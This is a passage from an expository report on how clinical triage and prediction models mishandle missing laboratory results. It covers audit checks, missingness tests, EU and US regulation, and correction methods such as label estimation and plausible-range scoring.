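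Data from a trauma centre in Bordeaux show how easily a developer could misjudge what a missing value means. Catoire and colleagues suggest that staff may skip an oxygen reading when a patient does not seem badly hurt. Yet among their 678 patients, information on low oxygen was missing for 32.7% of those with severe injuries and 13.7% of the others. That works out to severe injuries in 40% of the patients with missing information and 18% of the rest. A model trained there would treat a missing value as a sign of severe injury. It would raise false alarms at a hospital where staff do skip the reading in stable patients, and a model trained at that hospital would miss severe injuries in Bordeaux.

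The same data provide little evidence about which method is best. Catoire and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Separate models for each pattern of missing values scored 0.165, multiple imputation 0.228, and multiple imputation with indicators 0.299. Giving every patient the average risk of 21.7% would have scored 0.170, which is better than multiple imputation with or without indicators.

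Other recent work tests missingness shift directly, but mostly by creating it artificially. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) simulates cases where the reasons for blanks change between a clinical model's development and its use. *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026) trains neural networks on data in which half the values are missing for reasons related to the data, then tests them on data with random blanks or none. *MIRRAMS* (2025) proposes a training method meant to withstand unknown patterns of blanks, though poorly chosen simulated blanks during training can harm its performance.

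In 2020, Groenwold called for research to measure how much changes in testing practice affect real prediction models. Gao and colleagues (2025) and Catoire and colleagues (2026) still list the question as future work.

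## How to find the error in a working system

A hospital can look for the error in a triage tool it already uses, even if the vendor keeps the model secret. It needs a log of every score and of the inputs the software had at that moment. The current patient record is not enough, because it includes results that arrived after the score. If the software scored a patient at 08:00 with the lactate field blank and the result arrived at 11:30, the record now shows the result. "Untested" below means untested at the time of the score.

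The four checks are ordered from cheapest to most expensive. Only the last, random testing, measures what the missing results would have been.

### Check 1: compare tested and untested patients

The auditor calculates calibration and sensitivity separately for patients with and without a result, then repeats this for each site and each group of patients. The split by site matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In the invented hospital where every untested patient scored 2.8%, suppose the 800 who looked well came to the main building and the 200 who could not get a test came to a branch clinic:

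| Untested patients | Deteriorations predicted | Deteriorations observed |
|---|---|---|
| Main building (800) | 22.4 | 8 |
| Branch clinic (200) | 5.6 | 20 |
| Both (1,000) | 28 | 28 |

Twenty deteriorations when the model predicted 5.6 is far more than chance would produce. A smaller clinic would be harder to judge. With 20 untested patients, the model would predict 0.56 deteriorations, and two or more would occur about 11% of the time even if the scores were right. The auditor would therefore have to pool data from several months or several similar clinics.

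The split must also match the reason the results are missing. If the 200 patients had gone untested because they could not pay, and had come to both sites equally, the table would show no difference between the sites. A split by insurance might show a difference.

Poor calibration is evidence that the scores are wrong, but low sensitivity can occur even when they are right. With a threshold of 5%, the tool flags none of the 1,000 untested patients, so its sensitivity among them is 0%. It would also be 0% if all 1,000 had looked well and had a true risk of 1%, because few patients in a low-risk group reach any useful threshold. Low sensitivity still shows how many patients the hospital is missing, whatever the cause.

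Check 1 doesn't work if the outcome label requires the missing test, as many sepsis labels require a blood culture. Untested patients then have no recorded cases, so sensitivity can't be calculated for them, and any score above 0% looks too high. An auditor who trusted that result would lower untested patients' scores even further.

### Check 2: use outcomes that need no test

The auditor needs outcomes that can be recorded without a laboratory result, such as death, admission to intensive care or an emergency return within a few days. The auditor groups patients by score and compares these outcomes between tested and untested patients in each group. Suppose that among patients who scored between 2% and 4%, 1% of those tested and 3% of those untested die within 30 days. Patients with similar scores then have very different risks. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used this kind of check to find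 the small group of untested patients in which 15.6% had a major cardiac event.

A gap like this may have other explanations. Patients in comfort care often go untested and then die, so the auditor should count them separately. Tested patients may also have survived because their results led to treatment, so part of the gap may reflect missed treatment rather than misjudged risk. Either way, someone should read the charts of the untested patients who died.

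The three outcomes are not equally reliable. Death is the hardest to miss if the hospital links its records to a death register, but most missed illnesses are not fatal. Admission to intensive care depends on a free bed and a clinician who notices that the patient is getting worse, and staff who overlooked a patient at triage may do so again. An emergency return is recorded only if the patient comes back to the same hospital, and someone who could not afford the test may not be able to afford a second visit.

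Because these gaps in the record mostly hide harm to untested patients, a higher rate of bad outcomes among these patients is strong evidence of a problem, while equal rates are only weak reassurance. Outcomes also cannot show which test would have helped, since a death within 30 days does not prove that the patient's lactate was high on arrival.

### Check 3: delete a known result and rescore the patient

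This check needs a copy of the software that staff can run on altered records. The auditor takes patients who had both the test and the condition, deletes their test results, and runs the software again. If the software flags 80 of 100 confirmed cases with their results and 50 without them, then 30 patients were flagged only because they had a test that others do not get.

Rescoring can also reveal how a model whose formula is secret treats a blank. The auditor deletes the result, notes the score, and then enters different values until one gives the same score. In the invented lactate formula, a blank filled with a normal value gives 3.9%, the same as entering a lactate of 1.0. With the missingness indicator, the blank gives 2.8%, which corresponds to a lactate of 0.57, close to the bottom of the normal range. This would show a clinician that the software treats an unmeasured lactate as an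 unusually reassuring one.

The auditor has to delete everything that an untested patient's record would lack, which is often more than one field. Chen and colleagues trained models to predict which results were missing in intensive care data, and the models were almost perfect for sodium (an AUC of at least 0.98). The best predictor was whether the patient had a bilirubin result, because the larger of two standard blood panels includes both tests. If the auditor deletes only the bilirubin result, the record will still contain a sodium result, which many patients who weren't tested for bilirubin lack. The auditor also has to delete the test order and any treatment that followed the result.

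Even then, tested patients are an imperfect stand-in. Clinicians usually tested them because something looked wrong, and the same signs may keep their scores up after the deletion. Suppose that 80 of the 100 confirmed cases had a fast pulse. Without the test result, the tool still flags 48 of those 80 (60%) but only 2 of the 20 others (10%), which gives the 50 above. If only a fifth of the ill patients who go untested have a fast pulse, the tool will flag about 20% of them, not 50%:

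0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%

An auditor can make this correction for recorded signs if the mix among untested cases is known, but it usually isn't, because nobody has identified those cases. The auditor can't correct for signs that nobody wrote down.

The check also does not show how many untested patients are ill. Somebody has to test them to find out. Rescoring measures only how often a blank result causes the system to miss a patient who has the condition. Most untested patients do not have it, so multiplying the 30 lost cases per 100 by the number of untested patients would greatly overstate the number of missed cases.

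### Check 4: test a random sample of untested patients

In this check, the hospital offers the test to a random sample of the patients who would otherwise go untested. The study of 434 patients described earlier ran 14 biochemistry tests whether or not a clinician had ordered them, which shows this is feasible on a small scale.

Suppose a hospital has 9,000 untested patients a year, tests 500 of them at random and finds 10 with the condition. The estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.0% to 3.7%, so the hospital is missing between about 90 and 330 cases a year. If the hospital finds none, the rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 54 cases a year.

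A hospital can learn more from the same number of tests by sampling some places more heavily, as long as it records each patient's chance of selection. Say that 8,000 of the untested patients attend the main building and 1,000 the branch clinic, and the hospital tests 250 at each:

| | Untested patients | Tested at random | Cases found | Estimated cases among all untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
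| Main building | 8,000 | 250 | 2 (0.8%) | 64 |
| Branch clinic | 1,000 | 250 | 20 (8%) | 80 |
| Both | 9,000 | 500 | 22 | 144 (1.6%) |

Dividing 22 by 500 would give 4.4%, nearly three times the weighted estimate. The sample also shows that the clinic, with a ninth of the patients, has more than half of the missed cases.

Following up the results may be a much larger burden than the tests themselves. If 2% of the sample is ill, and the test detects 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones, 500 tests produce 9 true positives and about 25 false ones. Doctors have to follow up all 34 patients, most of whom will have worried and had further tests unnecessarily. An ethics committee may well accept this for a blood test if patients consent. Few would accept cardiac catheterisation of people chosen at random, so when the usual test is invasive, the hospital has to rely on Check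 2 or use a less invasive test.

Random testing is harder to justify ethically during a shortage of culture bottles, because a bottle used on a randomly chosen patient can't be used on one who looks septic. But if a clinic has 50 spare tests a week and 200 patients with an equal claim to them, drawing lots is a fair way to choose, and nobody loses a test they would otherwise have had. Doing nothing also raises an ethical problem, since the hospital would go on using low scores that it has never verified.

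Random testing has limits. Some patients will refuse, and they may differ from those who accept. The sample cannot include people who never reached the hospital, and its results apply to one place and period. Where random testing is impossible, a hospital can compare triage teams that test more with teams that test less, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did.

### Are the results missing completely at random?

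A vendor or laboratory may claim that results are missing because of harmless accidents, such as lost samples. Chen and colleagues propose testing this claim with the explainable boosting machine, the model that adds up a separate contribution from each input.

The analyst gives blanks a code that no real result can have, such as −5 for bilirubin, and trains the model to predict the outcome. The model learns a contribution θ for the code. Contributions average zero over all patients, so if the blanks are completely random, θ should be close to zero. The test divides the estimate by its standard error, which gives the square root of a Wald statistic, W:

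√W = θ̂ / SE(θ̂)

If the blanks are random, this ratio approximately follows a standard normal distribution. An estimate of −0.35 with a standard error of 0.10 gives a ratio of −3.5. Chance alone would produce a ratio at least that far from zero about once in 2,000 times. The minus sign means that a blank lowers the score.

The standard alternative is Little's test, from 1988, which checks whether patients with different patterns of blanks have the same average recorded values. Chen and colleagues compared the two on intensive care data from which they had deleted patients' ages, either at random or depending on the other variables. They made 200 datasets of each kind for each share of missing ages. The table shows how often each test rejected the hypothesis that the ages were missing completely at random, at a significance level of 5%:

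| Share of ages deleted | Deleted at random: Little's test | Deleted at random: Chen's test | Deleted by a rule: Little's test | Deleted by a rule: Chen's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 8.0% | 100% | 91.0% |
| 20% | 7.0% | 0.5% | 100% | 88.5% |
| 30% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 89.0% |

Little's test raised false alarms about 5% of the time, as a test at the 5% level should. Chen and colleagues emphasise that their test raised fewer when 20% or 30% of the ages were missing, but it also missed about a tenth of the datasets with non-random blanks. In an audit, calling the blanks random when they are not is the worse mistake, so Little's test looks better on these figures. The advantage of the newer test is that the analyst can see on a curve how the model handled the blanks. Neither test was tried on deletions that depended on the hidden age itself, the situation most like a clinician's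 decision not to test.

Rejecting randomness also reveals little in a hospital, because clinicians choose whom to test. Failing to reject it can be misleading. Suppose that, of the invented hospital's 1,000 untested patients, 444 looked well and had a 1% risk, while 556 could not get a test and had a 10% risk. The average risk of the untested patients would be 6%, the same as that of the tested patients. A model with no other inputs would learn a θ of about zero, and Chen's test would not reject randomness.

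The same type of model can reveal blanks filled with an average. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that measures how sharply each curve bends at each point, marks roughly the most unusual 5% of points, and checks whether the input's average is among them. It found a suspicious spike for 4 of 13 continuous inputs. A hospital can run these analyses on its own records. Because they need a model with readable curves, they show problems in the data, not necessarily in the vendor's software.

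### Threshold tests for undertesting

The audits so far examine scores. An auditor may also want to look for undertesting, because it corrupts the labels. In the simulations by Chang and colleagues, clinicians test patients whose risk exceeds a threshold, which can differ between groups. If real clinicians do the same, a threshold test can estimate each group's threshold from the data. Statisticians developed the method to look for bias in police searches, where a search corresponds to a medical test and finding contraband corresponds to a positive result.

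A simpler approach compares only the share of tests that are positive, but that share can differ between groups even when clinicians use the same threshold for both. Suppose clinicians test everyone with a risk above 10%. If all the tested patients in Group A have a risk of 15%, about 15% of their tests will be positive. If half the tested patients in Group B have a risk of 15% and half have a risk of 65%, about 40% will be positive. Judged by these shares alone, clinicians would seem to demand stronger signs before they test Group B.

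A threshold test estimates how risk is distributed among each group's patients and the level of risk at which clinicians start to test them. It fits both estimates together to best match the group's testing rate and share of positive results, usually across many hospitals or departments at once. If the estimated threshold is 10% for Group A and 20% for Group B, Group B is probably undertested.

The answer depends on an assumed shape for the distribution of risk, because nobody observes the risks of untested patients. It also cannot distinguish a clinician's reluctance to test from a closed laboratory, since both can look like a high threshold. It describes a group, so it cannot identify which patients needed a test. A random sample from Check 4 would directly test its assumptions.

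### Reporting standards

Journals and reviewers have two main standards for medical prediction models. One, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), lists 27 items that authors should report and replaces a 2015 version. Authors should describe how much data was missing, how they handled it, and how users should deal with unavailable inputs. They should also state whether they assessed the outcome consistently across social and demographic groups.

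Full compliance with the checklist would have helped with the 11 bloodstream-infection models whose developers reported neither how much data was missing nor how they handled it, but it would not necessarily have exposed the error. A developer can state that they replaced blanks with normal values and still satisfy the checklist. Asked about the outcome, a developer could truthfully answer that the same definition of sepsis applied to everyone, even if one group had fewer of the cultures that the definition requires.

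PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging a model's quality and the risk of bias in its evaluation. It has 34 questions, 16 on development and 18 on evaluation, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* lists topics they cover, including the handling of missing data, the definition of the outcome, and whether each input is available when clinicians would use the model. A reviewer checking the availability of inputs would ask what a score calculated on arrival does when there are no laboratory results.

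But reviewers can judge only what developers have published. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older PROBAST as its main tool, partly because many of the studies lacked the details that PROBAST+AI asks about. According to the paper, a full PROBAST+AI assessment would mostly have shown that the studies were poorly reported, not that they were biased. PROBAST+AI can therefore justify a suspicion, but confirming it requires data on untested patients.

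### European law

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk in Annex III. EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, shows the Act as in force, but the main duties for high-risk systems have not begun. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national oversight bodies were late. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that need outside certification, which could include a ward's sepsis alert.

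Many existing tools will be exempt for longer, because the duties will apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so the deadline for a hospital's software may depend on whether the hospital counts as a public authority.

Once the duties apply, Article 10 of the Act will require developers to state what they assume their data measure, check the data for biases that could affect people's health, and identify gaps. A conscientious developer would have to write down that the label treats untested patients as healthy. A regulator could then see the assumption but not how many patients it harms, because the Act does not specifically require anyone to follow up or test a sample of untested patients.

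The 2026 amendment does make Check 1 easier. Comparing groups can require sensitive data such as ethnicity, which European privacy law restricts. The European Union already allowed developers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases, with safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use the systems, including hospitals.

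### US guidance

In the United States, the main question is whether software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration addresses this in its current final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets a law that exempts some decision-support software from device regulation.

To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, one of which is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves and need not rely mainly on the software. To support that review, FDA recommends that the output show relevant unknowns, including missing input values. In one FDA example, a program suggests treatments for kidney failure and shows whether any expected information was missing from the record.

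This recommendation is directly relevant to the error, but it does not apply to most triage tools. FDA considers clinicians making urgent decisions unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning, so software for such decisions cannot qualify for the exemption. Its examples of devices include alerts for sepsis, alerts for deterioration based on hourly pulse and oxygen readings, and a program that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient. The guidance does not cover what regulation requires of these devices. The law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), adds that FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Software that advises patients directly is also a device under the guidance.

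Oversight may be weaker in practice than these categories suggest. *Addressing missingness in predictive models that use electronic health record data* describes the algorithms in health records as mostly unregulated and often opaque to users, and finds that guidelines contain little about missing data.

A notice of missing inputs would have exposed part of the error. A nurse who reads "lactate not measured" beside a score of 2.8% knows that the score isn't based on a normal lactate result. She would not learn from the notice that the software had treated the blank as normal, or that patients at her clinic with the same blank deteriorate 10% of the time. A model with 97 inputs will also have blanks for almost every patient, so staff may stop reading the notice. A low score with no alert does not prompt staff to act. FDA warns that people rely too much on automated advice, especially when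 they are in a hurry, and that one result is a failure to act because nothing prompted them.

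## How to correct models and triage rules

A hospital can correct the error in its records, in the model's inputs, in the training labels, or in the decision that follows a score. Records come first, because the other corrections work better when the records include the reason a result is missing.

### Recording the reason for a blank

In the invented hospital, all 1,000 untested patients scored 2.8% because nothing in the record separated the 800 who looked well from the 200 who could not get a test. One extra field would separate them, and software could fill in much of it from data the hospital already has:

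| Reason for the blank | Where to find it | What the blank says about risk |
|---|---|---|
| No clinician has seen the patient yet | Times of arrival and first contact | Nothing |
| A clinician saw the patient and ordered no test | Visit log and order system | Probably low |
| The test was not available | Laboratory's opening hours and working equipment | Nothing about the patient's health |
| The result is pending or lost | An order without a result | Probably raised, because somebody wanted the test |
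| The patient refused or could not pay | Only from staff or the patient | Unclear, possibly raised |

Data on test availability has to show which tests the laboratory could run that day. An official list of services would have been wrong for most of the health centres in Sierra Leone described earlier.

Staff cannot give a reason for every test they did not order, since there are dozens for each patient. If a form requires a reason for each one, many will click the first option. It is more practical to ask only about the few tests whose results could change the patient's care.

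A model cannot use the new field straight away, because past records lack it and the hospital needs outcomes for each reason a test is missing before it can estimate the risks. Until then, staff can apply a simple rule, such as not letting a blank result lower the risk score when the laboratory was closed. Developers could also use the field to label patients, counting an untested patient as healthy only if a clinician examined them and chose not to test, and treating other untested patients as unknown.

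### Recovering results from elsewhere in the chart

Sometimes another part of the chart indicates what a missing result would have been. In *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms*, Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues (2025) studied a health index in 1,000 adults new to primary care at a North Carolina hospital. The index counts how many of ten measurements are unhealthy. When a measurement was missing, they looked for a diagnosis that implied an abnormal value. For example, they counted a patient with diabetes but no HbA1c result as having an unhealthy HbA1c.

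Reviewers had already spent 100 hours searching the charts of 100 patients by hand. The researchers then wrote a program that matched search terms against diagnosis codes, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to suggest more terms. The language model never saw a patient's chart. The 100 patients had 413 missing values:

| Method | Search terms | Values recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reading charts | 20 | 45 (10.9%) |
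| Program with the clinicians' terms | 20 | 51 (12.3%) |
| Program with the language model's own terms | 656 | 3 (0.7%) |
| Program with terms the language model suggested after seeing the clinicians' list | 950 | 55 (13.3%) |
| The same, after two clinicians removed unsuitable matches | 79 | 45 (10.9%) |

The language model was almost useless without the clinicians' examples. With the examples, its terms matched 275 diagnosis codes in the sample, and both clinicians rejected 32 of these (12%). For instance, they found "pulmonary hypertension" irrelevant to the measurement it was supposed to indicate.

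The final program and the reviewers each recovered 45 values. The program recovered 28 values for CRP and the reviewers only 10, partly because the reviewers had judged some infections irrelevant. The program therefore recovered at least 18 values that the reviewers did not and, since the totals are equal, the reviewers recovered at least 18 that the program did not. Nobody measured the missing values, so the study cannot show how often either was right.

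The program recovered only 531 of the 4,009 missing values (13%) across all 1,000 patients, and 327 of these were for CRP. It could change a blank only to "unhealthy", so it could not make an untested patient look safer. But it needs a diagnosis to work from, which a patient whom nobody has examined does not have.

A triage model would also need strict rules about the timing of the diagnoses it uses. "Sepsis" was one of the search terms for CRP, so if a sepsis model used diagnoses that doctors recorded after the score, its inputs would include the diagnosis it was meant to predict. Old diagnoses are a problem too, because an infection from last year is weak evidence of the patient's CRP today.

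### Handling blanks the same way in development and in use

Many test results will still be missing, so developers have to decide how the model should handle them. A common mistake is to use one method when building or testing the model and another in live use.

In the invented hospital, 60 of the 1,000 tested patients deteriorated, and 36 of these had a lactate high enough to be flagged. An evaluator who leaves out everyone without a result finds a sensitivity of 60% (36 of 60). The live software fills blanks with a normal value, so it flagged none of the 28 untested patients who deteriorated, and its sensitivity in use is 41% (36 of 88).

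*Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* reports a simulation of such mismatches. The researchers simulated 100,000 patients for building each model and another 100,000 for testing it, and a fifth of patients had the outcome. The models used two inputs, one of which was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients. Across 600 scenarios, the researchers varied the reasons for the missing values, sometimes changing them between development and testing. They repeated each scenario 100 times.

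They compared leaving out incomplete records, filling in an average, estimating the value from the other input, multiple imputation, and fitting a separate model for each combination of available inputs. They asked which methods produced the best model for a given use, and which gave an accurate estimate of its performance in that use. The answers depended on whether the live model would accept blanks:

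- If the software will accept blanks, developers should handle them in the same way during development, testing and use.
- If the software will give no score until every input is available, developers should use complete data or multiple imputation that includes the outcome.

The outcome helps to estimate a missing input, but nobody knows it yet at triage. A model built using the outcome to fill in missing inputs is therefore suited to complete records, and it may perform worse on records with filled-in blanks. QRISK, a British score for the risk of heart disease, has this mismatch. Its developers filled in missing values using multiple imputation that included the outcome, but the live version fills blanks with averages. The researchers say that a score used on both kinds of records would ideally have a separate model for each.

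The accuracy of a model's estimated performance depended more on how evaluators handled missing values in testing than on how developers had handled them when building the model. This helps hospitals that buy models, because they can handle missing values in their own evaluations the way the live software does, even if the vendor used a different method.

The researchers also tried the methods on 6,600 patients who had lung surgery at two English hospitals, 204 of whom died within 90 days. Mismatched methods again often gave misleading estimates, although multiple imputation and estimation from other inputs gave similar results. This was a mild test, because the data they received excluded every variable with more than 20% of its values missing. By comparison, lactate was missing about 90% of the time in the Duke study.

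The advice to use one method for missing values throughout follows partly from how the study defined accuracy. The researchers treated performance in the test data as performance in real use, so using the same method in both had no error by definition. The simulation still shows which mismatches do damage. When a value's absence depended on the value itself, no method gave an accurate estimate of how the model would perform with complete data.

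Evaluating the model with missing results handled as they are in the live software gives an accurate measure of its performance, but doesn't make the score safe. The evaluation would correctly report a sensitivity of 41%, and the model would still miss all 28 untested patients who deteriorate. Fitting a separate model for each combination of missing tests has a similar weakness, because the model for patients without a lactate result would learn the same 2.8% average. This approach would also require 4,096 models for just 12 tests that may each be missing.

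### Estimating labels for untested patients

Better inputs cannot correct a model whose training labels count every untested patient as healthy. Chang and Wiens designed a method for this problem, Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization (DCEM). It replaces the automatic negative label with an estimate and revises that estimate in rounds:

1. Train a risk model on tested patients only, since their labels are reliable.
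2. Train a second model to predict each patient's chance of being tested (t̂) from the recorded data and the patient's group. This model then stays fixed.
3. Give every patient a working label Q. For a tested patient, Q is the test result, 1 or 0. For an untested patient, Q is the risk model's current prediction, such as 0.3.
4. Retrain the risk model on everyone, using the working labels and a penalty.
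5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

In step 4, the model looks for the predicted risk ŷ that minimises:

L(Q, ŷ) + Q × L(recorded label, ŷ × t̂)

L is the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from a label. The first term keeps the prediction close to the working label. The second term is the penalty. It uses the rule from the section on labels that a patient has a positive label only if they are both ill and tested, so the chance of a positive label should be about ŷ × t̂.

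For an untested patient the recorded label is 0, so the penalty lowers the predicted risk, and it does so more when a test was likely. Take an untested patient with a working label of 30%. Considered alone, this patient's prediction after one update would be:

| Chance of being tested | Predicted risk after one update |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 90% | 24% |

Frequently tested patients therefore move down the ranking relative to rarely tested ones, which counteracts the original bias. If the updates acted on this patient alone, they would lower the predicted risk every round. Tested patients with similar records prevent this because their labels do not change.

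The penalty also makes each positive test count twice in training, which pushes scores up. Chang and Wiens judged their method by how well it ranks patients, and ranking does not show whether a score of 10% means a 10% risk. A hospital that flags patients above a fixed threshold would have to check calibration separately.

### Results against simpler methods

One alternative is to stop after step 1 and train only on tested patients. Another is to reweight the tested patients so that each also represents similar patients who weren't tested. A tested patient who had a 25% chance of being tested counts as four people, and one who had a 1% chance counts as 100.

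Chang and Wiens compared the methods in their simulation settings described earlier, in which the group with less illness had more tests. They varied how illness depended on the patients' characteristics. The last column of the table gives the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate. A value of 0 means the model works equally well in both groups.

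| Method | Median AUC | Lowest and highest AUC | Median gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested patients only | 0.808 | 0.623 to 0.876 | 0.052 |
| Reweighting | 0.829 | 0.598 to 0.874 | 0.048 |
| DCEM without the penalty | 0.767 | 0.733 to 0.813 | 0.056 |
| DCEM | 0.791 | 0.763 to 0.820 | 0.031 |

Reweighting had the best median AUC but also the worst single result. It becomes unstable when some patients have a very small chance of being tested, because a few unusual patients then dominate the training. DCEM was somewhat less accurate in the typical case but avoided the worst failures. That may be preferable, because a hospital cannot tell from its own labels which case it is in.

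The advantage disappears when testing rates are very high or very low. When most ill patients are tested, training on tested patients is good enough. When there were fewer than a third as many tests as ill patients, every method did poorly and DCEM did worse than some of the others, so hospitals with the fewest tests would gain the least.

In the sepsis experiment described earlier, DCEM came closest to a model trained on all the true labels. DCEM's gap between Black and White patients was 0.105, and three other methods had smaller gaps, though one of these ranked patients worse than chance. The simulated testing policies used only breathing rate and blood pressure. Even the model trained on the true labels ranked patients poorly, so better labels could not have made this a good sepsis model. The inputs were also crude, because the researchers coded missing results as −9999.

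### Patients who are never tested

If a patient has no chance of being tested, the penalty is zero and the estimate does not change. Chang and Wiens state that their method cannot learn in this situation. At a clinic without a laboratory, the method would apply what the model had learned from tested patients elsewhere. Reweighting fails too, because no tested patient can represent the clinic's patients.

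DCEM also assumes that the record contains everything relevant that clinicians know. The invented ECG example violates this assumption. DCEM would start from the risks learned from tested patients, 47% for a normal ECG and 30% for an abnormal one, and end at about 55% and 45%. It would still wrongly rank patients with a normal ECG as higher risk.

In *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring*, Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues (2025) allow for such hidden information. Their method extends the threshold tests described in the previous section to several stages of care, and assumes that clinicians judge risk partly from signs nobody records, such as slurred speech. They fit the model to clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes together.

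The team tested it on simulated patients whose outcomes it had hidden from the models. The calibration error is the average difference between predicted and observed risk:

| Method | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with known outcomes only | 0.722 | 0.302 |
| Unknown outcomes counted as negative | 0.739 | 0.166 |
| Joint model of decisions and outcomes | 0.786 | 0.040 |

As in the ECG example, counting unknown outcomes as negative did better than leaving those patients out. But the simulated patients followed the joint model's own assumptions, which favours that model. Sadhuka and colleagues also applied the model to emergency visits in Boston. It estimated that women were sent to intensive care once their risk of death reached 5.1%, and men once theirs reached 4.5%. The data showed deaths only among admitted patients, so nobody can check the model's predictions for those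 who went home.

For slow diseases, the stage at diagnosis can also reveal undertesting, because a group whose cases are usually advanced when doctors find them probably had too few tests earlier. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, use the stage at diagnosis to estimate how many more people would have a diagnosis if everyone were tested as often as the best-monitored group. In British records, patients with diabetes had about ten times the odds of getting a urine test for kidney disease within six months. A standard model predicted too few diagnoses in patients without diabetes, by a factor of 1.55 relative to what would be expected at the best-monitored group's testing rate, and the correction reduced the factor to 1.01.

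That scenario never happened, so the comparison depends on the method's own estimates. The simulations are firmer evidence because the true disease stages were known. In them, the factor fell from 1.34 to 1.02. The method assumes that the disease only gets worse and that advanced cases are found equally fast in every group. Neither assumption fits sepsis well, since patients can recover within days and a clinic without a laboratory may miss even severe cases.

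All these methods use assumptions in place of the missing results. To learn about patients it doesn't normally test, a hospital has to test some of them, as in the random sample described in the previous section.

### Scoring the whole plausible range

Until better data exist, a hospital can set the software to calculate the score twice when a result is missing, once with the lowest value the patient might plausibly have and once with the highest, instead of filling in a single value.

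In the invented lactate score, a patient whose lactate could be anywhere from 1 to 4 has a risk between 3.9% and 31%. That range includes the 10% threshold, so the software should report "cannot rule out" and ask for the test or a clinical review. Other ranges lead to other actions:

| Plausible lactate (mmol/L) | Risk | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.9 | 3.4% to 7.7% | Keep the low score |
| 1 to 4 | 3.9% to 31% | Report "cannot rule out" and order the test or a review |
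| 2.5 to 5 | 12% to 50% | Flag the patient now, without waiting for the result |

The rule requires a test only when the result could change the decision, so it is less strict than software that gives no score until every input is available. Such software would delay all three patients.

The range for an untested patient should be based on information about that patient. If every untested patient gets a range of 1 to 4, the software reports "cannot rule out" for all of them and does not sort them. Normal vital signs support a lower upper limit, as does a record that an experienced clinician examined the patient and saw no need for the test. If the test was not done because the laboratory was closed, the range should stay wide.

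Tested patients with similar recorded data are a convenient source for the range, but untested patients may differ from them in ways nobody recorded. Results from a random sample of untested patients would be better. The formula may also be wrong for untested patients, because its risk estimate for a lactate of 4 comes from people a doctor was worried about. For patients who seemed well, the top of the range could be too high and lead to unnecessary tests.

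When a model has many inputs, assuming the worst value for every blank at once will put nearly everyone over the threshold, even though few patients would have all those abnormal results together. The software can instead draw many plausible combinations of the missing values, as in multiple imputation, and report "cannot rule out" if more than, say, 10% of them give a score above the threshold. The hospital has to choose that percentage, and a lower one means more tests. The software can also work out which single test would do most to show whether the patient's score is above the threshold.

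### The cost in tests and alerts

The invented hospital gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose lactate works as well in its untested patients as in its tested ones, where it was high in 60% of those who deteriorated and about 17% of the others. Rounded to whole patients, the results would be:

| Who gets the extra test | Tests | Deteriorations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 untested patients | 1,000 | 17 | 170 |
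| Only the 800 who looked well | 800 | 5 | 138 |
| Only the 200 who could not get a test | 200 | 12 | 31 |

Testing the 200 takes about 17 tests for each deterioration found, compared with about 167 among the 800. A hospital that records why a result is missing could therefore find most of the deteriorations with a fifth of the tests. Without that record, it would have to test everyone or guess which patients to test.

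The 200 are also the hardest to test. A clinic without a laboratory can't run a lactate test, so the rule has to specify something staff there can do, such as repeating the vital signs after an hour, phoning a doctor, sending a sample to another site or transferring the patient. If a patient may have sepsis, a review should start at once, because the result may not be worth the delay.

Clinical reviews are limited too, so a clinic that can review only 50 of the 200 patients could start with those whose recorded data are most worrying and choose randomly from the rest. If it chose all 50 at random, it would review about 5 of the 20 patients who will deteriorate. That is a poor result, but the original software would have flagged none of them. The other 15 would still be labelled "cannot rule out", which is at least accurate and might lead staff to act if a patient gets worse.

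Extra tests can take capacity from other patients. If the laboratory can run only 200 more tests a day and the rule requires 1,000, results will arrive late for everyone, including patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. If the number of treatment places is fixed, testing also has to happen before staff fill them. In the example with two sites and 100 places, 200 tests at site B would identify its 20 high-risk patients, but the programme could treat them only if it had kept places open.

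Frequent messages can cause alert fatigue, which Lotspeich and colleagues describe as a well-known source of burnout among clinical staff. In most cases, "cannot rule out" should therefore appear in the patient list and interrupt staff only when the upper end of the range is very high.

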